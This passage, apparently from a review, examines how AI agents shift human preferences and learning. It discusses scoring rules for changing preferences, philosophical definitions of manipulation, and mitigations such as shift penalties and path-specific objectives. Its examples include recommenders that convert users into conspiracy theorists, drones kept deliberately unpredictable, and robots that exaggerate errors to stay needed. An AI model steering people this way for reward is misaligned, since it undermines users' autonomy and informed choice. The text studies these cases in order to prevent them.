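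If one policy is best according to every set of preferences *θ* the person could come to have, designers don't need to decide which preferences count. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*, and the designers have to choose a rule for scoring whole histories. Adding *θ* to the state of an ordinary MDP doesn't avoid this choice. The most natural way to write the reward then scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, which is itself one of the disputed rules.

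In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives 10 to doing nothing and −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory. Converted Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to being shown one. Over five steps, the totals are:

| Preferences used for scoring | Always show | Never show |
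|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −500 | 50 |
| Bob's at the end | 500 | 50 |
| Bob's at each step | 300 | 50 |
| Those Bob would have without the system | −500 | 50 |

A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step converts him, whereas one that scores every step by his initial preferences leaves him alone. With only two steps, the first system would also leave him alone, because that scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic problems in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person's long-run average reward is higher than any the unchanged person could get, scoring each step by the person's current preferences favours making the change once the horizon is long enough.

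A defender of that scoring rule could reply that −100 is too small a penalty, and that if Bob dreads conversion, his objection should grow with the number of steps ahead. But converted Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and this could go on without end. The rule also adds the two Bobs' numbers as if they were on the same scale. In another example, a person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After the change, they give 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone both before and after the change, yet over ten steps, leaving them alone scores 50, while influencing them until the last step scores 185.

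#### The same numbers with a different story

Scoring by initial preferences seems right for Bob. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She rates a nudge −100 when she's tired, but 100 when she's energised, and when energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she's tired and won't want it.

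Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana, though some would call the nudging paternalistic. A rule based only on these numbers can't separate the two cases, so treating them differently requires information the model leaves out, such as how the change came about or what Diana thinks of her own tiredness.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules. Besides Bob, the table includes Derek, a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being a poet.

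| Objective | Whose preferences score a step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Final | The person's at the end | Convert | Push, but stop at the last step |
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had by then without the system | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
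| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, with no influence on them allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

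The final objective gives an agent the most freedom to influence people, since it counts only the preferences a person ends up with. An agent pursuing it would convert Bob even if it planned only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished replies, comes closest to this objective, and that recommenders trained on clicks come closest to the real-time objective. Both comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions.

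Using a person's initial preferences creates the opposite problem, because the agent can block changes the person might welcome. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie likes while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and loses interest, the agent will draw him back in. Retraining on fresh preferences may not help, because by then he will have said again that he wants conspiracy theories.

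Derek's case shows that an agent can act on someone's initial preferences and still change them. Such a change is less obviously bad than Carroll and colleagues suggest. They mark the push into poetry as undesirable, but a person can reasonably care more about writing poems than about being happy. They do say that their verdicts are their own and that readers may disagree.

Under the natural-shifts objective, people's preferences can change, but the agent is judged only by the preferences they would have developed without it. This requires an estimate of what those preferences would have been. For a social media feed, the baseline could be chronological posts, random posts or no platform at all. The constrained objective prohibits any influence on preferences, whereas softer methods only penalise it, and in most of the examples the constrained agent ends up doing nothing.

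#### Changes that every version accepts

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable. A policy π qualifies only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every *θ*,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored by *θ* and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the agent picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. It never has to add one version's numbers to another's.

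This rule allows some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all think staying stuck is worst, so the agent may encourage either one. For Bob and Diana, the rule permits only inaction. It would also stop Tian and colleagues' robot from redirecting the operator, because someone who wants the full tray scores every other tray as worse. If the robot represented the operator's deeper aim of finding a tray with room, the change would be acceptable to everyone. So how cautious this objective is depends on how well the designers have described what the person wants.

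### What would a good teacher do?

A music teacher has a pupil who finds Bach dull. If only the pupil's initial preferences count, the teacher should play something else, but if only the final ones count, any method is fine as long as the pupil ends up loving Bach. Neither standard describes good teaching, and philosophers have proposed several alternatives.

One approach is to ask whether the person endorses the change. As Carroll and colleagues relate, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards as judged by themselves. The grateful pupil passes this test, but so does converted Bob. Richard Pettigrew therefore asks for agreement both before and after the nudge, an idea that ParetoUD generalises. This agreement comes from the person's *global* utilities, which also give weight to what they value at other times, so they don't have to like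 the nudge when it happens. For example, a pupil who is bored today but cares about her future tastes can agree to the lessons in advance.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) judges a preference by how the person formed it rather than when they held it. It argues that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences and may ignore others, and it gives more weight to preferences people reach by deliberating over all the information in front of them. The tray robot would do badly by this standard because it withheld the one fact that mattered, while a teacher who explains how a fugue works would do well.

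#### When nobody can know beforehand

Paul's better-known work casts doubt on relying on a person's agreement in advance. A *transformative experience* changes a person's core values and is so new that they can find out what it is like only by having it (1000-Word Philosophy, *Transformative Experiences*, 2025). Becoming a parent is new in this way and changes core values. Tasting durian for the first time is also new in this way, but it leaves the person's values unchanged. On the standard view, a rational choice is the one with the highest expected value, but people can't assign a value to parenthood when they don't know what it will be like for them. Paul (2019) compares the problem to being invited to become a vampire when friends who have accepted can't properly describe what it is like.

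Paul concludes that nobody can make such a choice both rationally and authentically, although *Who are you?* notes that one might doubt whether a rational choice needs this kind of knowledge. Paul suggests choosing on the basis of *revelation*, meaning whether one wants to discover what the experience will be like. On this view, a good teacher would invite the pupil to find out what it's like to know this music well, without promising that she'll love it.

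Curiosity seems too weak a test on its own, since Bob might be curious about conspiracy theories. *Choosing to be changed* objects that revelation neglects moral reasons and a person's *practical identity*, roughly the commitments that define who they take themselves to be. Bob could cite either as a reason to turn the system down. Paul's problem doesn't arise for the trays, because nobody has to experience a full tray to understand it. Someone could have just told the operator.

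#### Wanting to want something

In *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard argues that people come to value something through a gradual process rather than a single leap into the unknown. She calls the work of coming to value something *aspiration*. As Thomason summarizes her view in a review of the book, people who become parents imagine parenthood, read about it and spend time with children, and the decision is one moment in a longer process. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard distinguishes valuing a thing from believing it to be valuable. Most people believe that opera is valuable, but those who value it also act and feel in characteristic ways.

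Callard's example is a music student who enrols in a class and struggles to stay awake in it. The student acts for what Callard calls a *proleptic* reason, one that rests on a value she can so far only partly see. Carroll and colleagues list Callard among those who find no rational basis for decisions that change the self, but this seems to be a misreading. According to Thomason, Callard uses proleptic reasons to explain how such a person can act rationally.

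The student's case also shows a gap in the formal model. She gives Bach a low score today but wishes she didn't, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about which preferences to have. They suggest letting people score the change itself. Suppose the student gives −1 to each of five concerts and 20 to becoming someone who enjoys them. Going to the concerts is then worth 15 by her initial preferences, instead of −5, and the teacher doesn't need the approval of the student's future self. Scoring the change could also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, if Diana wishes, when tired, that she were someone who exercises and Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies.

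Callard thinks people like this student need help. DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes her calling aspirants "characteristically needy people", because they can see that their grasp of what is valuable falls short. A good teacher may therefore push a pupil well past what she enjoys now. The teacher may even use grades or treats to keep her going, provided they help her come to value the music for itself. This reasoning is harder to apply to a pupil who attends only because her parents sent her.

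An artificial agent would first have to work out who wants to change. A student who nods off at a concert she longs to enjoy behaves much like one who is merely bored, and an agent that models only behaviour would treat them alike. The agent could ask them, but if it is rewarded more when people change, it benefits when they say they want to, and it may have influenced their answer.

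## Where does teaching end and manipulation begin?

A music teacher who uses grades to keep a reluctant pupil practising is steering her, and most people would still call it teaching. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting someone to do what they weren't initially inclined to do. That description covers both piano lessons and fraud, so a definition must also specify how the influence works or what it does to the person.

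Four of the behaviours described earlier make good test cases. Tian and colleagues' robot arm exaggerated its own error so that operators would correct a false belief sooner. One of Hong and colleagues' cooking agents left a plate within its partner's reach, and another stood in the way of the onions until its partner turned to the tomatoes. Sagheb and colleagues' drone kept people unsure whether it would give way, so that they would keep yielding.

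### Influence that people can't see

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an especially influential definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describes manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since nobody can weigh or resist an influence they don't know about.

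By this definition, the exaggerating robot arm manipulates its operator, who sees the arm veer but can't tell how much of that motion the robot causes. Tian and colleagues built this ignorance into their model by having the operator assume that the robot contributes nothing to the motion. But a tennis coach who sends more balls to a pupil's weak backhand without saying so does much the same thing. Good teachers often don't explain what they're doing, and a young child often couldn't follow the explanation anyway.

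The definition also misses manipulation that people can easily notice, such as guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. Carroll and colleagues (2023) defend the link between manipulation and covertness by reclassifying such cases. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't assent has been coerced. But the definition of coercion they cite requires that the target has only one acceptable option left. If a son visits his mother because she sighed on the phone, and he noticed the tactic and didn't assent to it, she still hasn't coerced him, because he could have stayed at home.

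Perhaps manipulators have to hide their intention, even if they don't hide their influence. That fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning to ruin him, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness only as a proxy for manipulation, partly because guilt trips can manipulate people without being hidden. For what they call subliminal techniques, they borrow a distinction between three things a person may be unaware of: the attempt to influence them, the way it works, and its effect on their decisions or values. If the person is unaware of any of these, a regulator would ask whether the technique significantly reduces their capacity to act on their own values. The operators of the robot arm didn't notice that they had improved, so a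 regulator would ask this about the technique used on them. The technique would probably pass, because a person who understands the arm can do more of what they want with it. Covertness therefore seems more useful as a reason to examine a technique closely than as a definition of manipulation.

### Influence that gets around reasoning

Other philosophers define manipulation by what happens to the person's reasoning. If manipulation must literally bypass reason, the definition covers something like the popular idea of subliminal advertising, but leaves out guilt trips and most other everyday tactics, because their targets still deliberate. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad. It would include gruesome pictures of the effects of smoking, and dressing up for a job interview, which tells an employer little about how the candidate behaves from day to day.

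The line between teaching and manipulation is even harder to draw for physical skills. Some motor learning is involuntary, as with the misleading cursor, so a physiotherapist who retrains someone's walk may bypass that person's deliberation for much of the session.

Massimo Renzo's account avoids this difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he holds that a manipulator uses the target's reasoning instead of bypassing it, and intends the target to respond badly to the reasons they have, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. The robot arm's planner, by contrast, aims to make the operator respond better to how the arm really moves. The plate doesn't interfere with reasoning either, since having one at hand is a real reason to serve the soup. But someone about to cross the drone's path needs to judge whether it is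 safe, and the drone benefits from making that judgement harder.

The account doesn't settle how to judge blocking the onions, because philosophers disagree about which reasons count. Tomato soups were worth double, so the partner had a reason to cook them, but in the recordings used to train the agent, the partner knew only that they lacked some information. If reasons include facts the person has no access to, the agent helped its partner act on one. Otherwise, it stopped the partner from acting on the only reasons they had.

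### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago leads Othello away from all three standards. The account also covers people who manipulate by telling the truth. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep another person off a plane mentions some real recent crashes.

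The robot arm is an odd case for this view because it gives the operator misleading evidence to produce a true belief. But if the robot misjudges how fast the operator learns, the operator can overcorrect and end up with a new false belief.

Whether that mistake counts as manipulation depends on a dispute among Noggle's successors. Some think the influencer must regard the induced belief as faulty, while others think the belief must actually be faulty. It seems more natural to say that the robot taught badly than that it manipulated anyone, which favours the first view. But a recommender trained only on clicks may not represent whether its users' beliefs are true. In that case it couldn't regard any of them as faulty, so it would never count as a manipulator on the first view.

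Pressure is a harder problem for accounts that define manipulation as trickery. A friend who threatens to sulk may be sincere. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discuss a physician who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The intimidated patient gives in without being convinced. Faden, Beauchamp and King place this between persuasion and coercion, and call it manipulation. Blocking someone's path is similar, because it makes one option harder to take without making anything false seem true.

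In 2025 Noggle suggested that pressure is manipulative when it leads people to act against their own better judgement, which is a kind of mistake, like a false belief. A cook who takes a tomato because the onions are out of reach is adjusting sensibly to an obstacle, not making that mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this difference with an example from Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. The man changed what the officer believed, but he changed only the psychiatrist's situation. Claudia Mills would apply the word "manipulation" only to some influences of the kind he used on the officer.

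While the agent stands in front of the onions, its partner is in the same position as the psychiatrist. But Hong and colleagues wanted a lasting effect. They describe a person who, after repeated blocking, avoids an ingredient even when it is no longer blocked. By then the only remaining change is in the person, so applying an account like Mills's would mean examining how the habit formed.

### Harm and self-interest

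Manipulation often harms people, and the harm makes it worse, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any people argue that harm is all that's wrong with it. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She is better off, even by her own standards, but it still seems that the friend should have used an honest method if one was available.

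Whether the agent benefits doesn't separate teaching from manipulation either. Influence, as defined at the start, always raises the agent's expected reward, so the teaching robot arm gains just as the drone does. A tutor with a bonus for exam results also gains from teaching well. A more informative test is whether the agent would gain as much if the change made the person worse off. The robot arm would gain less, because its designers made its reward depend on the accuracy of the operator's belief. The drone would gain just as much, because its reward depends on its own progress and on avoiding collisions, but not on the time the person loses.

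The cooking agents fall in between. They share a score with their partner, but somebody else decided what earns points. Hong and colleagues call such influence a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows more than its partner can coach them, while one that poorly understands human preferences can push people to do "better" at the wrong thing.

The table applies each idea to the four cases.

| | Hidden? | Undermines reasoning? | Tricks the person? | Applies pressure? | Harms the person? |
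|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exaggerating the error** | Yes | No | Not if the belief ends up truer | No | Only through early mistakes |
| **Leaving a plate** | Only the purpose | No | No | No | No |
| **Blocking the onions** | Only the purpose | Disputed | Only if the partner draws a false conclusion | Yes | Restricts their choice |
| **Staying unpredictable** | The robot's aims | Yes | Probably | Yes | Costs them time |

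Every column gives some reason to object to the unpredictable drone. The entry under trickery is "probably" because designers penalised the drone for hitting people, so anyone who yields because they think it isn't trying to avoid collisions has a false belief. The plate gives little reason to object. The accounts disagree about the other two cases for opposite reasons. The robot arm misleads its operator in order to help, while the blocking agent is easy to see but doesn't leave its partner free to choose.

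### Measuring manipulation by AI systems

Most of these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind, and it is unclear how to apply them to an algorithm that has no intentions in the ordinary sense. Michael Klenk's account is easier to extend. He defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the influence shows them real reasons to do what the influencer wants. Carroll and colleagues instead describe four properties that researchers could try to measure in a system: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

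Researchers can look for an *incentive* in a causal diagram, as with the workshop robot, although it is often unclear what the diagram should include. Finding an incentive doesn't show that the system acts on it, or that anything is wrong. Changing people is the purpose of some products. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what pupils believe.

One test of *intent* that Carroll and colleagues discuss has four conditions: the system could have acted differently, it can observe whether the result happens, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and it benefits. The teaching robot, which plans how to change the operator's belief, comes close to meeting all four. The agent with the plate is harder to assess because it had learned that putting a plate there was valuable, but nobody gave it a separate model of what its partner would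 do next. So someone applying the test can attribute intent more confidently to a helpful agent with a readable plan than to a harmful agent without one.

Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation also creates a problem. An agent trying actions at random might once do something covert and harmful that happens to raise its reward, which looks more like an accident than manipulation.

Researchers can measure *covertness* by asking people whether they knew what the system was doing, but people may be wrong about how it works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test people's understanding of the system, for instance by having them predict its behaviour. The unpredictable car would rightly do badly on this measure, but so would an excellent tutor whose methods are hard to follow.

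Judging *harm* requires a comparison with how the person would have turned out without the system, which is the comparison the natural-shifts objective uses. If any large change from how the person started counted as harm, learning would be harmful. For the robot arm, researchers can find out how operators would have turned out by letting some of them learn alone. For a news feed, they would also have to decide which changes in political opinion are harmful, and people won't agree on that.

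Combining the properties doesn't remove these problems. If manipulation requires all four, a chatbot that openly makes its users feel guilty for logging off doesn't count as manipulative. Franklin and colleagues recommend identifying manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness. That would include the robot arm's exaggeration unless harm were also required, as it was in the draft law they were discussing. An even broader proposal counts all intentional influence as manipulation, which would include the maths program as well. The four measurements are probably more useful for describing a system than for deciding whether it is manipulative.

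### Tests a designer could run

Designers can learn more about what their agent does to people without an agreed definition of manipulation. They could begin by checking whether it leaves people with truer beliefs. This check works well for the robot arm, whose bias anyone can measure, but badly when the agent controls the fact in question. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a drone will give way early, and the drone then starts to decide by tossing a coin. After enough crossings, the person will be 50% sure, which is exactly right, but only because the drone has made itself unpredictable. The check should therefore include facts the agent can't change, such as what its designers reward it for.

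Another check is whether the influence would still work if the person knew how it worked. Alan Strudler gives a similar sufficient condition for manipulation, that the influence works only because the person is unaware of how it works. The plate would pass easily, and saying "You're nearer the hatch, so I've left you a plate" might even work better than leaving it in silence. Disclosure would probably make the blocking unnecessary, since a partner who heard that tomato soups were worth double could go and get tomatoes. When an explanation would work as well as a push, the designer has to justify the push. By contrast, people who learned that the drone would always stop in time would have little reason to wait for it.

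This check can pass manipulation and reject legitimate training. A guilt trip can still work after it is disclosed, because the target usually knows about it already. A fire drill may not, because people who know the time of the drill won't behave as they would in a fire. But office workers can agree in advance to unannounced drills. An operator could likewise agree that the arm may sometimes exaggerate its errors during training, without being told when.

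Good teachers make themselves unnecessary, so another test is whether the person can now *do without the agent*. Tian and colleagues' reward encourages this by penalising the robot for intervening. An app rewarded for minutes of use would have the opposite incentive. The plate fails this test harmlessly, because it never taught anyone anything. A more serious weakness of the test is that successful indoctrination passes it. Bob, the convert from the previous section, can go on believing in conspiracies without any further help.

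In the blocking case, a partner who keeps choosing tomatoes after the agent steps aside may or may not have understood the scoring. To make the test more demanding, researchers could move the bonus to onions and display the points for every soup. A partner who had understood the scoring should switch fairly soon, while one with only a habit might carry on as before.

Finally, designers can ask people whether they *endorse the process*. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. Users could also say afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that users' answers may conflict with a platform's interests. As with the chatbots' advice, designers have to ask about the method as well as the result.

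The answer also has to be informed. According to Franklin and colleagues, an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. Researchers can check the first three conditions, but the last would make the test circular here, because manipulation is what the test is meant to detect.

Disclosure seems the most informative test for these four cases, because it separates the plate from the drone and suggests a gentler alternative to blocking. It would be a poor test for a chatbot that relies on guilt, where asking people whether they endorse the process should reveal more.

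### Is there a neutral way to act?

Sagheb and colleagues argue that an agent can't avoid influencing people. Drivers may learn to be defensive around an autonomous car that often merges aggressively, and to drive aggressively around one that always yields. Tian and colleagues also regard influence on what people learn as inevitable. A surgeon has the same problem. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon who gives both figures still has to put one first.

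If every available action teaches people something, a developer that refuses to predict the effects will still cause them, but without having chosen them. A car company that never models how drivers adapt may still make local drivers more aggressive, and it will be slower to find out. On this argument, planning for influence is the responsible course, because developers can only choose between good effects and bad ones.

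The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Jones isn't excused for this bump just because some bumping was inevitable.

Both points seem right, and they apply to different decisions. A drone has to give way at some distance, and the designers can't be blamed if people learn something about when to walk from whatever distance they choose. But if the designers also choose to vary the distance so that people never learn when it is safe to go, they need a reason that the people in the room could accept.

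There may be no sharp point at which influence becomes manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clearest examples more or less closely, depending on features such as how far the influence exploits psychological weaknesses, how transparent it is, and whether its effects are unwanted. None of these features is required, and most come in degrees. Cohen also thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, since it includes the small tactful manoeuvres that put nervous people at ease. He uses the word much more broadly than most people do, which leaves open the question of when manipulation is wrong.

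The robot arm shows how gradual the change from teaching to manipulation can be. The robot could announce that it will double the apparent bias on the first trial, or it could double it without saying so. It could also keep exaggerating the bias after the operator has learned the true one, because its designers now reward it for being needed. The push on the first trial is physically identical in all three versions, but each version is harder to defend than the one before, so a designer can rank them without knowing where manipulation begins.

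Anne Barnhill similarly recommends that applied ethicists identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some other right. To judge a car that uses uncertainty to make drivers yield, we would then ask who had the right of way. Gibert's view is less helpful for the blocked onions, because no one has a right to the onions in a video game, but a player who found out why the agent kept getting in the way might still feel used.

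## How can an agent's influence on learning be limited?

An agent steers people when doing so raises its reward, so designers can change what earns reward. They can also limit which plans the agent may choose. Lawmakers and AI companies can add rules about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Rewarding what people can do alone

The workshop robot created the screwdriver habit because it earned a reward for guessing the person's next move. Its designers could instead take the robot away after 20 jobs, watch the person do 20 more, and reward the robot only for the correct tools the person picks in that second set. If the habit lasts, the person picks the right tool about 10 times. Without the habit they would be right all 20 times, so the robot has no incentive to create it.

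Buçinca and colleagues trained a policy using people's unaided test answers as the reward, but it didn't reliably improve learning. There is therefore little evidence yet that such rewards improve teaching.

The agent's reward comes late and is noisy. On a 20-question test, the score of a pupil who can answer 70% of such questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If one teaching method is 5 points better than another, the agent needs about 34 pupils per method for that gap to be twice its standard error, even if all the pupils are equally able. The test also has to contain new problems, or the agent can get its reward by drilling pupils on the answers.

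A more basic limit is that somebody has to know the right answer. Designers can measure the bias of a robot arm, but they can't measure how much a pupil should like Bach's music.

### Penalising changes that wouldn't have happened anyway

Where there is no right answer, designers can compare the person with how they would have been otherwise. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a person's preferences at step *t* as a list of numbers *u*ₜ, and the item they choose as another list *x*ₜ. Multiplying the two lists together gives the item's value to that person. The penalty for a shift in preferences is

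*D* = Σ E[ *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*v*ₜ ], summed over time steps.

Here *v*ₜ is a set of baseline preferences that the designers consider safe. The penalty is large when people value what the system shows them much more than they would have with those preferences.

The penalty depends on *v*. To illustrate how it changes with the baseline, using invented numbers, suppose a feed has shown someone mostly cooking videos, and they now value such a video at 9.

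| Baseline | Value of the video under the baseline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the start | 2 | 7 |
| Preferences after a feed of random items | 5 | 4 |
| Preferences after a feed of posts by friends who love cooking | 8 | 1 |

Carroll and colleagues used the first two baselines. They call the first very crude, because people's tastes change even without a recommender. The second, a random feed, approximates an ideal in which people could see everything available and decide for themselves how their tastes develop. But a random feed depends on what the platform hosts, so a site full of conspiracy videos would make a taste for them look natural.

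The training objective gave equal weight to an item's value under the person's current, initial and random-feed preferences, which is equivalent to subtracting a third of each penalty from the ordinary reward. It also added up values from different versions of the same person, which the ParetoUD rule avoids.

They tested the method on simulated users who chose more predictably when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could gain by moving them towards those preferences. The table shows average total scores for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning.

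| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty drew users' preferences towards one region, while the penalised one left them much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but the score in the first row falls by 30%, which few companies would accept willingly. The scores in the other two rows improve partly because the penalised recommender was trained on exactly those scores. The experiment shows that such a penalty can keep people's preferences near a chosen baseline, but it doesn't show that either baseline is good.

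A real platform can't look up its users' preferences, so it would have to infer them from clicks and predict how a new recommender would change them. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this. It ranked the recommenders correctly, but it gave the unpenalised recommender, the one that most needed flagging, a combined score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

The penalty would suit a tutor poorly, because it would be largest for the best lessons if the baseline were untaught pupils. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

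### Removing the reward for changing people

A shift penalty reduces the agent's reward when the person changes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes giving the agent no credit for the benefits of that change. It calls part of a situation *delicate* if designers can't easily say what it should be and deliberate influence could easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs.

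Let *Z*(*a*) be how the delicate part develops after action *a*, and let *ā* be a default action. An ordinary agent maximises *R*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), its total reward including whatever it gains through *Z*. An agent with a *path-specific objective* maximises

*R*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

the reward it would get if its action had all its other effects but the delicate part developed as it would have after the default. In the language of causal diagrams, this removes the control incentive on *Z*.

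Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10. A person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. If the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the agent evaluates every plan as though the person stays on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. It has no reason to help them out of the river, because the method only removes an incentive to do harm.

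The workshop robot shows the same problem with teaching. Suppose the person's habits and skills are delicate and the default is to leave the bench alone. Creating the screwdriver habit then counts as three unrewarded jobs followed by 17 at 50%, a total of 8.5, which is less than the 10 for doing nothing. Teaching the person to point at the tool they need also counts as 8.5, so the robot does neither, although teaching would have helped.

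Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service. They considered it fair to earn loyalty through good recommendations, though someone worried about compulsive use might disagree.

The simulated readers' interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed them somewhat, because readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders showed people the same topics more often and so changed their interests faster, whether or not they had an incentive to. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who is most interested in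 content that is also radicalising, which an agent would still recommend even if it had no incentive to radicalise anyone.

They also note that designers generally can't measure the required quantity by experiment, because nobody can observe what a person does after one action by the agent while the person's beliefs develop as they would have after a different action. A simulation can calculate it, but the result is only as accurate as its model of the person.

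### Why uncertainty about values calls for restraint

All these objectives require judging which changes are good, and agents will often be unsure. An agent that maximises expected value may still make a change when it is unsure whether the person would welcome it. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a person would value a change at 10 and a 20% chance that they would value it at −30. The expected value is 2, so the agent makes the change. Now suppose the agent can ask first and get a reliable answer, but asking reduces the value by 1. It then makes the change only if the person would welcome it, and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

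An agent that searches through many ways of changing someone will also tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated, which is a reason to distrust its estimates. Suppose it considers ten changes that are all worth 0 to the person, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The change that looks best will appear to be worth about 7.7 on average.

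A mistake of this kind is also hard to correct. A driver can complain if a car misjudges how much they mind waiting, but if a recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will approve of what it recommends. The agent loses the evidence that it was wrong, so it should require stronger evidence before changing what someone values than before giving them a tool.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) penalize an agent for causing changes in people that differ too much from changes its designers trust. This doesn't require the designers to know which changes are best.

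### Influencing people only when there is a way out

Physical safety is easier to define than a good change in someone's values. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, studied a robot that may influence people only while it still has a safe way to respond if the influence fails. Their method, SLIDE, solves a game in which the robot tries to reach a goal without a collision and an imaginary opponent controls the person. The value of a state *x* is

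*V*(*x*) = max{ *g*(*x*), min{ *l*(*x*), min over *u*_R of max over *u*_H of *V*(*x*⁺) } }

Here *g* is above zero in a collision, *l* is zero or below at a goal, and *x*⁺ is the next state after the robot's action *u*_R and the person's action *u*_H. If *V*(*x*) is zero or below, the robot can reach a goal without colliding, whatever the opponent does.

A robot that plans for every physically possible movement by a human opponent has to be very cautious. SLIDE therefore plans only for movements that are reasonably likely under a prediction model, given the robot's own plan. For example, if the robot is heading for a bottle, the person will probably turn to a mug. The state also includes the robot's current predictions, so the robot can plan for how those predictions will change as it watches the person.

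In the test, a robot arm and a simulated human arm reached for two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person tried to take a different type of object than the robot took. Each row of the table covers 1,000 trials.

| Robot and partner | Collisions | Reached a goal | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Prepares for any possible movement | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
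| Predicts the person but ignores its effect on them | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| SLIDE, partner who never changes goal | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE, partner who heads for the robot's goal | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

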